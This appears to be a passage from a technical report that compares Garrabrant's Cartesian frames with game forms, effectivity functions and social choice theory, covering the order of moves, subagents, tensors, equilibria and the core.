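The order of moves can be recovered from many matrices. If each world records every move the players made and the matrix comes from a game tree without chance moves, the matrix determines the order of the moves, except where players move simultaneously or one player makes several decisions in a row. Other matrices don't come from any tree, and it is less clear what "order" would mean for them.

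In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant describes much of his work on frames as "trying to infer extensive-form games from normal-form games". His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. Converting the game tree into a table of complete strategies is routine. Garrabrant then deletes the labels and asks when one can still tell from the pattern of repeated entries who moved when, and what they knew.

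### Time as a series of agents

*Time in Cartesian Frames*, the last essay in Garrabrant's series, begins with an example in which two people write a three-digit binary number. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe the second and Yosef the third, and each sees the digits already written. With Yosef as the agent, the frame has four columns, because Zoe can always write 0, always write 1, copy the first digit or reverse it. It has eight rows, because Yosef picks one of two first digits and one of the same four ways to respond to Zoe's digit.

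Yosef sees Zoe's digit before he writes the third one, but it doesn't count as observable under Garrabrant's definition. If Zoe's strategy is to copy the first digit, Yosef's choice of that digit determines hers, so the column for that strategy contains worlds with both values of her digit.

Garrabrant's solution is to hand Yosef's earlier decision over to the environment. He represents a time by a partition of W, in which two worlds belong to the same part if their histories agree up to that time. For a partition T, the new frame is built in three steps:

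- Put two of the agent's rows in the same group if, in every column, their entries lie in the same part of T.
- Let the environment choose the group as well as the column.
- Give the agent one option for each way of picking one row from every group.

After the first digit, Yosef's rows form two groups of four, so he has 4 × 4 = 16 options. Once we merge duplicates, the environment has four columns, one for each value of the first two digits. Yosef's options are now all the ways the third digit can depend on the first two, so he can observe Zoe's digit. Garrabrant calls a fact observable after time T if the agent of the new frame can observe it.

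The same construction works for player 1 in the centipede, whose rows are (w₁, w₁), (w₂, w₃) and (w₂, w₄). After player 1's first move, the parts of the partition are {w₁} and {w₂, w₃, w₄}. "Stop" forms one group and the other two rows form another. After merging duplicates, the new frame is:

| | 1 stopped | 1 continued, 2 stops | 1 continued, 2 continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **choose w₃ if asked** | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ |
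| **choose w₄ if asked** | w₁ | w₂ | w₄ |

Player 1 can now observe whether player 2 stopped. At the end of the game, when the partition separates all four worlds, player 1 has a single option left and becomes a bystander:

| Time | Player 1's options | Sets it can control | Sets it can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| **After its first move** | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| **End** | 1 | 0 | 16 |

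After its first move, Player 1 may still get to choose between w₃ and w₄, but it controls nothing because it may already have stopped. Garrabrant proves that, in general, as the partition becomes finer, the agent never gains control of a set and never loses the ability to observe one.

However, he takes the partitions as given, and his proofs hold for any series of ever finer partitions, even one that contradicts the order of play. Suppose we begin with the partition into {w₄} and {w₁, w₂, w₃}, as if the choice of w₄ came first. "Stop" and "continue, then choose w₃" now form one group, because neither leads to w₄. The new frame has the rows (w₁, w₁, w₂, w₄) and (w₂, w₃, w₂, w₄). Player 1 can control no sets and observe four, so control has again fallen and observation risen, although this partition puts player 1's last decision before its first. We therefore can't infer the order of moves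 from these two trends.

In a comment on the essay, Garrabrant outlines an approach that wouldn't depend on a chosen partition. The approach is to find every pair of partitions U and V such that some subagent could choose U while observing V. He thinks the limit on how fine U can be for a given V "looks a lot like time", but he doesn't develop the idea there.

### Trees with perfect information

A tree has perfect information if the players move one at a time and each sees all the earlier moves. Gurvich worked out in the 1970s which game forms come from such trees, and Gurvich (2017), in *Generalizing Gale's theorem on backward induction and domination of strategies*, restates the result. It combines tightness with a second property. A two-player game form is rectangular if

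- whenever the cells (x, y) and (x′, y′) contain the same outcome, the cell (x, y′) contains it too.

A two-player game form is rectangular if the cells of each outcome fill a rectangle, whose rows and columns needn't be adjacent. Gurvich proved that a game form with any number of players comes from a tree with perfect information exactly when it is tight and rectangular.

A complete play of a game tree occurs when each player's strategy makes the moves that the play requires of that player. If (x, y) and (x′, y′) both lead to the same play, then x makes all the moves required of the row player and y′ makes all those required of the column player, so (x, y′) leads to it as well. A matrix must therefore be rectangular to come from a tree without chance moves, whatever the players know when they move, and it must also be tight if the tree has perfect information.

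The centipede table is both rectangular and tight. It is rectangular because w₁ fills the top row, w₂ fills two cells of the first column, and w₃ and w₄ have one cell each. *On Nash-Solvability of Finite Two-Person Tight Vector Game Forms* gives a test for tightness: every set that meets all the columns must contain a whole row, and every set that meets all the rows must contain a whole column. The rows are {w₁}, {w₂, w₃} and {w₂, w₄}, and the columns are {w₁, w₂} and {w₁, w₃, w₄}. A set that meets both columns contains either w₁ or w₂ together with w₃ or w₄, so it contains a whole row. A set that meets all three rows contains w₁ together with either w₂ or both w₃ and w₄, so it contains a whole column.

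We can also read the order of moves from the table. Whoever moves first has at least two opening moves, and each complete play begins with only one of them. The first player's strategies therefore split into groups that have no world in common.

1. Both columns contain w₁, so player 2 can't move first. The top row shares no world with the other two, so player 1 moves first and either stops at w₁ or continues.
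2. The two remaining rows share w₂, so the next move isn't player 1's. Their columns, {w₂} and {w₃, w₄}, have nothing in common, so player 2 moves next.
3. If player 2 continues, only player 1's choice between w₃ and w₄ is left.

Tightness depends only on the effectivity function, but rectangularity doesn't, so two tables with the same effectivity function can differ in whether they come from a tree. The table of the agent that sees the weather is tight and rectangular, and it comes from a tree in which the weather moves first. The version with the extra column, in which the weather depends on the agent's plan, has the same effectivity function and is also tight, but it isn't rectangular. The world ur appears in the "take it only in rain" row under r and in the "always take it" row under the new column, but the cell in the "take it only in rain" row under the new column contains ns.

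Voting rules can fail in the same way. In one of Gurvich's examples, two voters each strike out one of three candidates, a, b and c, and a fixed rule picks the winner if both strike out the same one. Gurvich reports that such game forms are tight. If one voter strikes out a and the other b, c wins, so in a rectangular table c would also win when both strike out b. The same argument applied to b and c shows that a would win when both strike out b. No rule can satisfy both requirements, so no tree with perfect information gives this table.

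The theorem assumes that different endings of the tree have different outcomes. The two-box game where the agent sees the prize first has a tree with perfect information, but x and y each appear at two endings. Its table isn't rectangular, because "always open 1" finds the prize when it is in box 1 and "always open 2" finds it when it is in box 2, but "always open 1" doesn't find it when it is in box 2. The table would be rectangular if the worlds also specified the prize's location.

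Garrabrant suggests future work on frames that are a "partition into rectangles", which he suspects have a richer theory than frames in general. He interprets the condition as meaning that the description of the world is fine enough to fit the split between agent and environment. This condition is exactly rectangularity, so Gurvich's theorem is already part of that theory.

### The reduced centipede table has no tree of its own

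Merging duplicate strategies can leave a table that isn't the normal form of any tree. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger show this with the centipede game, whose full table has four rows. Two of them are identical, so merging leaves three.

1. Player 2 has two strategies, so it makes one decision with two choices. Two decisions would give it at least 2 × 2 = 4 strategies.
2. Player 1 has three strategies, so for the same reason it makes one decision with three choices.
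3. If player 1 moves first, player 2's decision follows one of the three choices and the other two end the game. Two rows would then be constant, but only the top row is.
4. If player 2 moves first, player 1's decision follows one of the two choices and the other ends the game. One column would then be constant, but neither is.

Hiding moves doesn't help. The earlier tree in which player 2 can't tell left from right gives each player the right number of strategies, but it has five plays and the table has only four worlds.

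This is consistent with Gurvich's theorem, even though the three-row table is tight and rectangular. Merging duplicates affects neither property, so the theorem can identify a table only up to duplicates. In the alternative proof in *Rectangularity and Tightness* (1998), Abdou therefore refers to a game form that is "equivalent" to one from a tree. One of Gurvich's examples has three rows and five columns, although the full strategies of its tree would fill four rows and eight columns.

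The result poses little problem for the frames programme for the same reason. Garrabrant treats frames that differ only by duplicates as equivalent, so he can accept the centipede tree as the source of the three-row table. His table for Yosef is also reduced. A full plan would specify a third digit for each of the four possible beginnings, so there are 2 × 16 = 32 full plans, four for each of the table's eight rows. If we want the duplicates back, we can reconstruct the tree from the reduced table and list all its strategies.

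### How much the table leaves open

Even up to duplicates, a table may have more than one tree. *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures* determines how different those trees can be. It covers finite trees without chance moves whose players never forget what they knew or did, and it allows imperfect information. Two such trees have the same reduced table of complete plays exactly when we can turn one into the other by repeating two changes, in either direction:

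- changing the order of two moves when the second mover doesn't see the first move, or making them simultaneous;
- combining successive decisions by one player into a single decision.

In the umbrella table where the agent can't see the weather, for instance, no two rows share a world and no two columns do, so either side could move first. In an example of the second change, a player chooses between x and y and then, after y, between a and b. A tree where the player chooses once among x, "y and a" and "y and b" gives the same three reduced strategies.

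For tables that come from a tree, this answers most of Garrabrant's question, even when information is imperfect. The remaining ambiguities don't affect what any player knows about the others when it acts. The answer requires each world to be a complete play, unlike the worlds in the sealed envelope example.

But the theorem starts from two trees and doesn't determine which tables have one. Rectangularity isn't enough, even if we allow hidden and simultaneous moves:

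| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | p | p | q |
| **B** | r | s | q |
| **C** | r | t | t |

Each world fills a rectangle. But rows A and B share q, and rows B and C share r, so the rows can't be divided into groups that have no worlds in common. The columns can't be either, because columns 1 and 2 share p, and columns 2 and 3 share t. So neither player can have a choice at the start, and no tree without chance moves gives this table. A frame can therefore fit its worlds perfectly, in Garrabrant's sense, and still have no order of moves.

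### Building a tree from a table

Other game theorists have asked how to choose a suitable tree for a given table. In *Normal Form Structures in Extensive Form Games*, Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson (1994) start from the normal-form information sets they had defined a year earlier. They say that a tree represents a normal-form game if, for each of these sets, the player makes the corresponding choice knowing that the opponents' strategies lie in the relevant subset. They give a necessary and sufficient condition for a representing tree to exist, and an algorithm that produces one whenever the condition holds. The discussion paper of the same title, Mailath (1993), notes that some games have no such tree.

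Two workers in Peleg's smoky office illustrate the difficulty. The air is clear only if both refrain from smoking:

| | second smokes | second refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **first smokes** | smoky | smoky |
| **first refrains** | smoky | clear |

The first worker's choice matters only if the second refrains, because the two rows agree in the other column. The table therefore gives the first worker an information set at which the second has refrained. By symmetry, it gives the second worker one at which the first has refrained. A tree representing the table would have to put each decision after the other, which is impossible. Here the conflict arises only because the description of the worlds is too coarse to record who smoked. If it did record this, all four cells would differ, these information sets would disappear, and a tree with simultaneous moves could represent the table.

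Sudhölter, Rosenmüller and Peleg (2000), in *The canonical extensive form of a game form Part II. Representation*, assume that every cell of the matrix has a different outcome. They discuss two people who each choose between a concert and a soccer game. The usual tree has one of them move first and hides that move from the other. The matrix is the same whoever moves first, but Sudhölter and his co-authors object that choosing a first mover destroys the symmetry between the players and might affect which outcome they expect.

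The canonical tree of Sudhölter and colleagues begins with a chance move that picks the order of play, with every order equally likely. The players then choose in that order, without learning the order or anyone's choice. The tree preserves the symmetries of the table and remains consistent when we delete strategies. When all players have the same number of strategies, no smaller tree preserves the symmetries. Sudhölter and colleagues prove that this is the only construction with these properties, apart from relabelling.

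For the umbrella table, a coin toss would decide whether the agent or the weather moves first, and the four cells would become eight endings. The coin toss adds an order that the table doesn't contain. Gurvich's theorem barely overlaps with this result, because a table with no repeated outcomes is tight only if one player has a single strategy.

### Partial and approximate time

Garrabrant also hoped that deriving time from a frame would lead to partial and approximate versions of time. The theorems about trees don't provide these. If we replace w₂ with w₁ in the bottom row of the centipede table, the table is no longer rectangular, so by Gurvich's theorem it has no tree. The theorem doesn't measure how close the table is to having one.

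Garrabrant wondered whether describing the world more coarsely, which can also make a fact observable, might be the same as letting time pass. A reply to his essay argues that it isn't, because handing a decision to the environment leaves the same worlds in the table, while a coarser description can change which worlds appear.

Another approach is to do without an order. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021) describes directly which events each player can distinguish, without specifying when anyone moves. Its games can have imperfect information and a continuous range of actions. But the paper takes the players' information as given, while Garrabrant wants to derive it.

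Garrabrant's hardest case is one he calls logical time. An agent receives a proof that it will take a certain action and must then choose, although its choice helps determine whether it receives that proof. He wants a sense in which deciding how to respond to the proof comes before the proof. The umbrella table with the extra column is a simple case of a similar kind, because the agent's plan affects the weather it then responds to. If the table's four worlds are complete histories, no game tree without chance moves produces it, since it isn't rectangular. An account of logical time would therefore need a notion of order that doesn't come from a game tree.

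## What changes when the agent is not a fixed player?

A game form has a fixed list of players. It covers every team they could form, but it can't divide a player into parts or describe one who has given up some options. Cartesian frames can do both, because they allow any split of the worlds between an agent and an environment. However, two agents' frames don't always determine what the two can do together, whereas a game form does.

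### One frame for every coalition

Any coalition in a game form has its own frame. The rows are the coalition's joint strategies, and the columns are the joint strategies of everyone else. A game form with n players therefore contains 2ⁿ frames, counting the coalition with no members and the coalition of everyone. The kingmaker's game form has eight:

| Coalition | Rows | Columns | Sets it can ensure |
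|---|---|---|---|
| **nobody** | 1 | 18 | only {a, b, c} |
| **the kingmaker** | 2 | 9 | only {a, b, c} |
| **player 2, or player 3** | 3 | 6 | only {a, b, c} |
| **the kingmaker and one other** | 6 | 3 | every non-empty set |
| **players 2 and 3** | 9 | 2 | every non-empty set |
| **all three** | 18 | 1 | every non-empty set |

The last column is the effectivity function. In general, the effectivity function of a game form lists what the agent of each of these 2ⁿ frames can ensure.

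All eight frames contain the same 18 combinations of strategies in different arrangements, so the same outcomes appear in each. We get from one frame to another by moving players between the rows and the columns. These moves never delete an option or split one player's choice between rows and columns.

### Four ways to redraw a frame

Suppose a couple may make soup, make curry or go out for pizza, and a friend may or may not join them. Write s₁, c₁ and p₁ for the three meals with the friend, and s₂, c₂ and p₂ for the same meals without:

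| | friend comes | no friend |
|---|---|---|
| **soup** | s₁ | s₂ |
| **curry** | c₁ | c₂ |
| **pizza** | p₁ | p₂ |

Garrabrant and colleagues define four operations on a frame (A, E, ·). Committing deletes some of the agent's rows. If the couple commit to eating at home, the frame becomes:

| | friend comes | no friend |
|---|---|---|
| **soup** | s₁ | s₂ |
| **curry** | c₁ | c₂ |

Assuming deletes some of the environment's columns. If we assume that the friend isn't coming, we get:

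| | no friend |
|---|---|
| **soup** | s₂ |
| **curry** | c₂ |
| **pizza** | p₂ |

Garrabrant applies this operation to the example in which a possible meteor strike leaves the umbrella agent in control of nothing. If we assume that no meteor strikes, the agent again controls whether it has an umbrella.

Externalising hands part of the agent's choice to the environment, as with Yosef's first digit. If the environment chooses between "home" (soup and curry) and "out" (pizza), the frame becomes:

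| | home, friend | home, no friend | out, friend | out, no friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **soup if at home** | s₁ | s₂ | p₁ | p₂ |
| **curry if at home** | c₁ | c₂ | p₁ | p₂ |

This frame suits the couple once something else has settled where they eat, such as a decision they made that morning. A companion operation externalises the other part of the choice, so that the agent decides only between home and out:

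| | soup planned, friend | soup planned, no friend | curry planned, friend | curry planned, no friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **home** | s₁ | s₂ | c₁ | c₂ |
| **out** | p₁ | p₂ | p₁ | p₂ |

Internalising works in the opposite direction. We divide the columns into groups, the agent takes over the choice of group, and the environment keeps a rule that picks one column from each group. If the umbrella agent that can't see the weather takes over the weather, the environment has nothing left to decide:

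| | only column |
|---|---|
| **take it, rain** | ur |
| **take it, sun** | us |
| **leave it, rain** | nr |
| **leave it, sun** | ns |

Externalising the weather again gives a different frame from the original. The rows form a rainy group {ur, nr} and a sunny group {us, ns}. The environment picks the group, and the agent has four plans, one for each way of picking one row from each group. This is the table of the agent that sees the weather. Garrabrant proves that, for an agent with at least one option, this procedure returns the original frame (apart from duplicates) exactly when the agent could already observe the fact in question.

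The opposite procedure gives the environment a similar advantage. If the couple externalise the choice between eating at home and eating out and then internalise it, the frame has four columns instead of two, because the friend can now decide separately for each.

None of these changes to the couple's frame is a change of coalition. If the couple are one player and the friend is the other, the game form contains four frames, one for each coalition, of sizes 1×6, 3×2, 2×3 and 6×1. Committing and assuming remove worlds that all four frames contain, and both externalised frames are 2×4, which matches none of the four sizes.

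A game theorist could write a new game form with three players: one who chooses between home and out, one who chooses the dish for a meal at home, and the friend. The two externalised frames would then be the frames of the first two players. Frames let us move between such lists of players without settling on one.

### Subagents

Garrabrant and colleagues use the operations to define when one agent is part of another. An additive subagent faces the same environment with fewer options, like the couple after they commit to eating at home. Formally, C is an additive subagent of D if, apart from duplicate rows and columns, we can write D as a table with rows Y and columns Z, and get C from that table by keeping only the rows in some subset X of Y.

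A multiplicative subagent relates to the whole agent as a player does to a team. Take a function f: X × Y × Z → W. The team D has rows X × Y and columns Z, while the member C has rows X and columns Y × Z, so the rest of the team is part of the member's environment.

This function is the outcome function of a three-player game form. C is the frame of the player with strategies X, and D is the frame of that player's coalition with the player who has strategies Y. Every coalition in a game form is therefore a multiplicative subagent of any coalition that contains it. Conversely, apart from duplicates and empty frames, every multiplicative subagent is a coalition inside a larger one in some game form.

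Under the general definition, C is a subagent of D if, for every column e of C, there is a map (g, h) from C to D and a column f of D with h(f) = e. If we think of D's agent as a team and C's agent as a member, the map describes how the rest of the team turns the member's choice into a choice by the whole team, and f is the state of the world outside the team. If C has at least one column, such a map exists, so D's agent can ensure everything C's agent can.

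Some subagents are neither additive nor multiplicative. Suppose the couple rule out pizza and then vote, with soup winning only if both vote for it. One partner's frame is:

| | other votes soup, friend | other votes soup, no friend | other votes curry, friend | other votes curry, no friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **vote soup** | s₁ | s₂ | c₁ | c₂ |
| **vote curry** | c₁ | c₂ | c₁ | c₂ |

This partner isn't an additive subagent of the couple, because the partner's frame has four different columns and the couple's has two. The partner isn't a multiplicative subagent either, because a team and its member have the same worlds in their tables, and pizza is missing from the partner's table.

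The decomposition theorem covers such cases. C₀ is a subagent of C₁ exactly when, for some C₂, C₀ is a multiplicative subagent of C₂ and C₂ is an additive subagent of C₁. The proof constructs C₂ by keeping only the options of C₁ that its parts can produce together. In the example these are soup and curry, so C₂ is the couple after committing to eat at home.

Unlike coalitions, two different agents can each be a subagent of the other. In an example of Garrabrant's, Alice can choose cake, choose pie or let Bob decide:

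| | Bob would pick cake | Bob would pick pie |
|---|---|---|
| **cake** | cake | cake |
| **pie** | pie | pie |
| **let Bob decide** | cake | pie |

Alice is a member of the team of Alice and Bob, which picks cake or pie. But if Alice commits to not delegating, the two columns of her frame become identical and merge, and her frame is then the same as the team's. The team is therefore also a subagent of Alice.

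### Coarser worlds

The split between agent and environment can stay the same while the description of the worlds changes. Given a function p from W to a set V of coarser worlds, we replace each entry w with p(w). Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of someone who may ask for chocolate, where o, a and c stand for getting an orange, an apple or chocolate:

| | oranges | apples | oranges and chocolate | apples and chocolate |
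|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ask** | o | a | c | c |
| **don't ask** | o | a | o | a |

If the agent enjoys either fruit at level 2 and chocolate at level 3, we can replace the snacks with these numbers. The kind of fruit no longer matters, and the four columns merge into two:

| | fruit only | fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| **ask** | 2 | 3 |
| **don't ask** | 2 | 2 |

Garrabrant and colleagues connect this to a problem raised by the decision theorist Leonard Savage, who asked what guarantees that the best act in a simplified decision problem is also best in a more detailed one. Frames can describe how the two problems are related, but that doesn't by itself guarantee that the same act is best in both.

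Effectivity functions can change level too. A row of the coarse frame lies inside a set T of coarse worlds exactly when the corresponding row of the original frame lies inside the set of detailed worlds that p sends into T. The agent can therefore ensure T in the coarse frame exactly when it can ensure that set of detailed worlds in the original frame.

A coarse world can correspond to several fine ones, since level 2 could mean an apple or an orange. Garrabrant and colleagues let the environment supply the missing detail. They use the same construction for subagents by treating a team's options as coarse worlds. A member and the rest of the team together choose the team's option, and the team's environment then determines the actual world.

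### Combining two separate frames

The tensor of two frames is meant to represent their agents acting as a team. For C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆), it has

- a row for every pair (a, b) of options;
- a column for every map (g, h) from C to the dual frame D*;
- the entry a·h(b), which equals b ⋆ g(a), in row (a, b) and column (g, h).

Here h maps each choice by the second agent to the environment the first agent faces, and g maps each choice by the first agent to the environment the second faces. The condition on maps ensures that both descriptions lead to the same world.

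The frame version of superadditivity follows directly. Suppose C's agent can ensure S with row a, and D's agent can ensure T with row b. In every column (g, h), the team's entry in row (a, b) equals both a·h(b), which is in S, and b ⋆ g(a), which is in T. The team can therefore ensure S ∩ T with row (a, b).

If S and T have no world in common, the tensor cannot have any columns, so the team vacuously ensures every set. Garrabrant takes this as a sign that the two agents overlap. For example, if an agent controls anything, its tensor with itself has no columns, because it can't make two contradictory choices. This never happens with disjoint coalitions in a game form, because their strategies can always be combined.

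We can test the tensor on the two players of a game form. If C is the first player's frame, the second player's frame is its dual, C*, and the columns of their tensor are the maps from C to itself. One of these is the identity map, which leaves every row and column in place. Its column lists the outcome that the game form assigns to each pair of strategies. Any other map adds a column that the game form doesn't have, so the team formed by the tensor can never ensure more than the real coalition of both players, and it may ensure less.

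In Peleg's shirt example, all four worlds differ, so the identity is the only map. The tensor has one column containing ww, wb, bw and bb, and the pair can bring about any of them, as in the game form.

Now consider a corridor light with a switch at each end. The light is on (x) when the switches are in the same position and off (y) when they aren't. Each person's frame is the matrix with rows (x, y) and (y, x). Besides the identity, there is a second map from this frame to itself, which swaps the two rows and the two columns. The tensor is:

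| | identity | swap |
|---|---|---|
| **both up** | x | y |
| **first up, second down** | y | x |
| **first down, second up** | y | x |
| **both down** | x | y |

In the game form, the pair can force x by putting both switches up. In the tensor, every row contains both x and y, so the pair can't force either outcome.

The extra column is there because the separate frames don't record how the two choices combine. Suppose the corridor has a third switch, and each switch reverses the light. After we merge duplicates, the first two people's frames are each still (x, y) and (y, x), just as in the corridor with two switches. But those two people can no longer control the light without the third person. The tensor correctly describes the three-switch corridor.

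The concert example lies between these cases. Its rows are (Bach, apart) and (apart, Stravinsky). Each row contains a world that the other lacks, so a map must leave both rows in place, and then the columns too. The tensor therefore gives the pair full control, although superadditivity alone guarantees much less:

| Game form | Guaranteed by superadditivity | Ensured in the tensor | Forced by the coalition |
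|---|---|---|---|
| **Shirts** | every non-empty set | every non-empty set | every non-empty set |
| **Concerts** | every set containing "apart" | every non-empty set | every non-empty set |
| **Corridor light** | only {x, y} | only {x, y} | every non-empty set |

The level of description affects what the team can force. If the worlds record only whether the two shirts match, the shirt table becomes the corridor table. The pair can force a match if we form the team first and then coarsen the worlds, but not if we coarsen first and then form the team with the tensor.

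Garrabrant found the same effect in a vote by Jack, Kate and Luke on whether to hold a party. When the worlds record who voted for it, the tensor of Jack's and Kate's frames is the dual of Luke's, as it should be. When the worlds record only whether the party happens, the tensor includes a column in which there is no party however Jack and Kate vote, although under majority rule their two votes are enough to hold it. The tensor includes this column because Jack's and Kate's coarse frames would be the same under a different system, in which a coin toss may make one voter a dictator.

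Garrabrant's remedy is the sub-tensor, which keeps only some of the tensor's columns, provided that we can still recover each agent's original frame from them. The corridor light has three sub-tensors: one with the identity column, one with the swap column and one with both. Choosing among them requires information about the corridor that the two frames lack. A game form's outcome function already contains this information.

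### The contrast with Arrow

Besides the contrast between preferences and actions, Garrabrant and colleagues note that in Arrow's theorem the individuals and the group rank the same alternatives, while a team in the theory of frames can have different options from its members. They hope this difference will help with the question of whether rational individuals can form an irrational group, because the same standard of rationality can then apply to a group and its members.

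Both differences hold for Arrow's theorem, but neither separates frames from game forms. A coalition's options in a game form are its joint strategies, which no member has alone. Peleg also moved away from Arrow for a related reason. Arrow had defined a constitution as a rule for aggregating preferences, and his theorem implies that no such rule is satisfactory, so Peleg defined a constitution as an assignment of rights. Frames add the ability to divide or restrict the individuals themselves.

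### Which split is the right one?

Garrabrant wanted to avoid assuming a fixed boundary around the agent. Rohin Shah, in a newsletter summary of the essays, connects them to earlier work on embedded agency, which stressed that no sharp boundary divides an agent from its environment. He describes the theory as a study of how a boundary could be constructed rather than assumed. Yet every frame has a sharp boundary, since each choice belongs either to the rows or to the columns. The four operations construct new boundaries, but each starts from a frame that already has one and produces another that is just as sharp.

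A further difficulty is that the formalism doesn't favour one split over another. The four umbrella worlds differ in three ways: whether the agent has an umbrella, whether it rains, and whether having or lacking the umbrella suits the weather. Any two of these facts determine the third. We can let the agent decide any one of them and the environment any other, which gives six different 2×2 frames. In one, the agent decides whether the umbrella suits the weather:

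| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **suits the weather** | ur | ns |
| **doesn't suit it** | nr | us |

All six meet the definition equally well, including the two in which the agent decides the weather. Shah therefore warns readers not to expect the theory to show how to find agents inside a neural network. Game forms don't identify the players either, but this matters less in social choice theory, where a committee or constitution already determines who the members are.

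Defenders can reply that a frame describes choice from the agent's point of view. Garrabrant presents frames as a way to add a first-person perspective to a third-person list of possible worlds. Garrabrant and colleagues likewise start from an agent's free choice among its acts, and cite Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition that the agent can make true if it pleases. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella treats the decision as open and the weather as given, even if the physical boundary between person and world is blurred.

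This answers the complaint about sharpness well. It helps less with choosing a split, because it assumes we already know whose choice we are describing. The weather's frame has the same form as the person's, so the mathematics doesn't show that only the person has a point of view.

Frames can at least show that two splits don't fit together. Suppose one agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella, and its environment determines the weather. A second agent chooses whether the first agent's choice suits the weather, and its environment determines whether the umbrella is carried. Any set of worlds that one agent can ensure overlaps any set that the other can ensure, so comparing what they can ensure reveals no conflict. But the tensor of the two frames has no columns. If the second agent makes the umbrella choice suit the weather, the weather has to change with the first agent's choice, but each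 column of the first agent's frame fixes the weather.

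## What follows from leaving preferences out?

Like game forms and effectivity functions, Cartesian frames leave out preferences. In *On the Continuity of Representations of Effectivity Functions*, Keiding and Peleg (2003) even count independence from preferences as an advantage of Gärdenfors's definition of a constitution over Arrow's.

Social choice theorists add each possible combination of preferences to a game form and ask whether the resulting game has a stable outcome. Garrabrant instead continues to study the options themselves.

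### Two games with the same shirts

Suppose the two people in Peleg's shirt example rank the four outcomes, from best to worst, in one of these two ways (the first letter is the first person's colour):

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| **Matching pennies** | ww, bb, wb, bw | wb, bw, ww, bb |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | wb, bb, ww, bw | bw, bb, ww, wb |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own strategy. Matching pennies has none unless the players randomise. The first person wants the shirts to match and the second wants them to differ, so whatever they wear, one of them would rather have worn their other shirt.

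In the prisoner's dilemma, each person prefers to wear white whatever the other wears. So both wear white, although each would prefer that both wore blue. Peleg identifies the two games with two paradoxes about individual rights that Gibbard published in 1974.

Peleg proves that no other procedure giving people the same rights avoids the first paradox. Suppose a game form lets each person settle only his or her own colour and has an equilibrium under the matching-pennies preferences. If the shirts match in that equilibrium, the second person must have a strategy that makes them differ, because the first person has no power to force a match. The second person would therefore switch. If the shirts differ, the first person would switch for the same reason.

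Dressing in turn does produce an equilibrium. The first person wears white and the second plans to clash, which gives wb. But this procedure gives the second person more power than the constitution does. Peleg suggests two other remedies, letting people randomise or changing the constitution.

### When two players always have an equilibrium

A finite two-player game form has an equilibrium under all preferences exactly when it is tight, meaning that for every set of outcomes, one player can force the outcome into the set or the other can force it into the complement. *On Nash-Solvability of Finite Two-Person Tight Vector Game Forms* traces the theorem to 1970, when Edmonds and Fulkerson proved it for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A 1975 result extended it to all preferences.

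If a game form isn't tight, some preferences leave it without an equilibrium. *Polynomial algorithms computing two lexicographically safe Nash equilibria in finite two-person games* (2021) gives a short proof, restated here in this report's terms. Choose a set S that the row player can't force and whose complement the column player can't force. Let the row player win if the outcome is in S and the column player win otherwise. Every row contains an outcome outside S, so the column player can always escape a loss by changing columns. Every column contains an outcome in S, so the row player can always escape a loss by changing rows. The game therefore has no equilibrium, like matching pennies.

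For tight game forms, the same researchers show how to construct an equilibrium. One player adopts a cautious strategy, a refined version of the strategy with the best worst outcome. The other player's equilibrium strategy leads to the outcome they like best among those the cautious strategy allows. When the shirt-wearers dress in turn, the second person's cautious strategy is to clash, which leaves wb and bw as possible outcomes. The first person prefers wb, so that is the equilibrium outcome.

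The theorem applies to frames once we give both sides preferences. A frame whose cells all contain different worlds isn't tight if each side has at least two choices, so some preferences leave it without an equilibrium. A coarser description may help, because merging outcomes never destroys tightness and can create it. For example, the shirt table becomes tight if we record only the first person's shirt, but not if we record only whether the shirts match. However, tightness in the coarser table guarantees an equilibrium only for preferences that ignore the details we left out.

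With three players, tightness no longer determines whether a game form has an equilibrium under all preferences. *A three-person deterministic graphical game without Nash equilibria* (2016) describes a tight game form with two strategies per player that lacks an equilibrium under some preferences, and another of the same size that isn't tight but always has an equilibrium. A frame that combines several people into one environment hides this difficulty, because the two-player theorem treats them as a single player with a single ranking, which they may not have.

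### Agreements and the core

A Nash equilibrium only has to be stable against changes that one person makes alone. Committee members can also agree to act together, so Moulin and Peleg used a different test of stability in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory*. An outcome x is dominated if some coalition can force the outcome to lie in a set B, and every member of the coalition prefers every outcome in B to x. The core is the set of undominated outcomes, and an effectivity function is stable if its core is non-empty whatever preferences people have.

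The core can be empty. In the kingmaker's game form, any two players can force any outcome. Suppose their rankings are

- a, b, c for the kingmaker;
- b, c, a for player 2;
- c, a, b for player 3.

Players 2 and 3 prefer c to a; the kingmaker and player 3 prefer a to b; and the kingmaker and player 2 prefer b to c. Every outcome is dominated, so the core is empty. The game still has a Nash equilibrium, in which players 2 and 3 each write down their favourite and the kingmaker names player 2.

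The rule under which three voters take turns striking out one of four alternatives is stable. Suppose each voter strikes out the alternative he or she likes least among those remaining, and x survives. A coalition of k voters can exclude at most k alternatives. To get an outcome that all its members prefer to x, it would have to exclude x and the k alternatives its members struck out, since each member likes x at least as much as the alternative that member struck out. That makes k + 1 alternatives, so no coalition can dominate x.

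For two players and finitely many outcomes, the core is never empty. Each player has a highest level they can guarantee, and can force the set of outcomes that reach it. The two players' sets always share an outcome, and any shared outcome that the players can't jointly improve on is in the core.

The shirt example therefore has a non-empty core, {ww, wb}, even under the matching-pennies preferences, where it has no equilibrium. At ww, the second person would prefer wb, but switching to blue doesn't guarantee it. If the first person also switched, the result would be bb, which the second person likes least. In the prisoner's dilemma, the core contains only bb, whereas the only equilibrium gives ww. The two concepts differ because a Nash equilibrium requires that nobody can gain while the others keep their choices fixed, whereas a coalition dominates an outcome only if it can gain whatever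 the others do.

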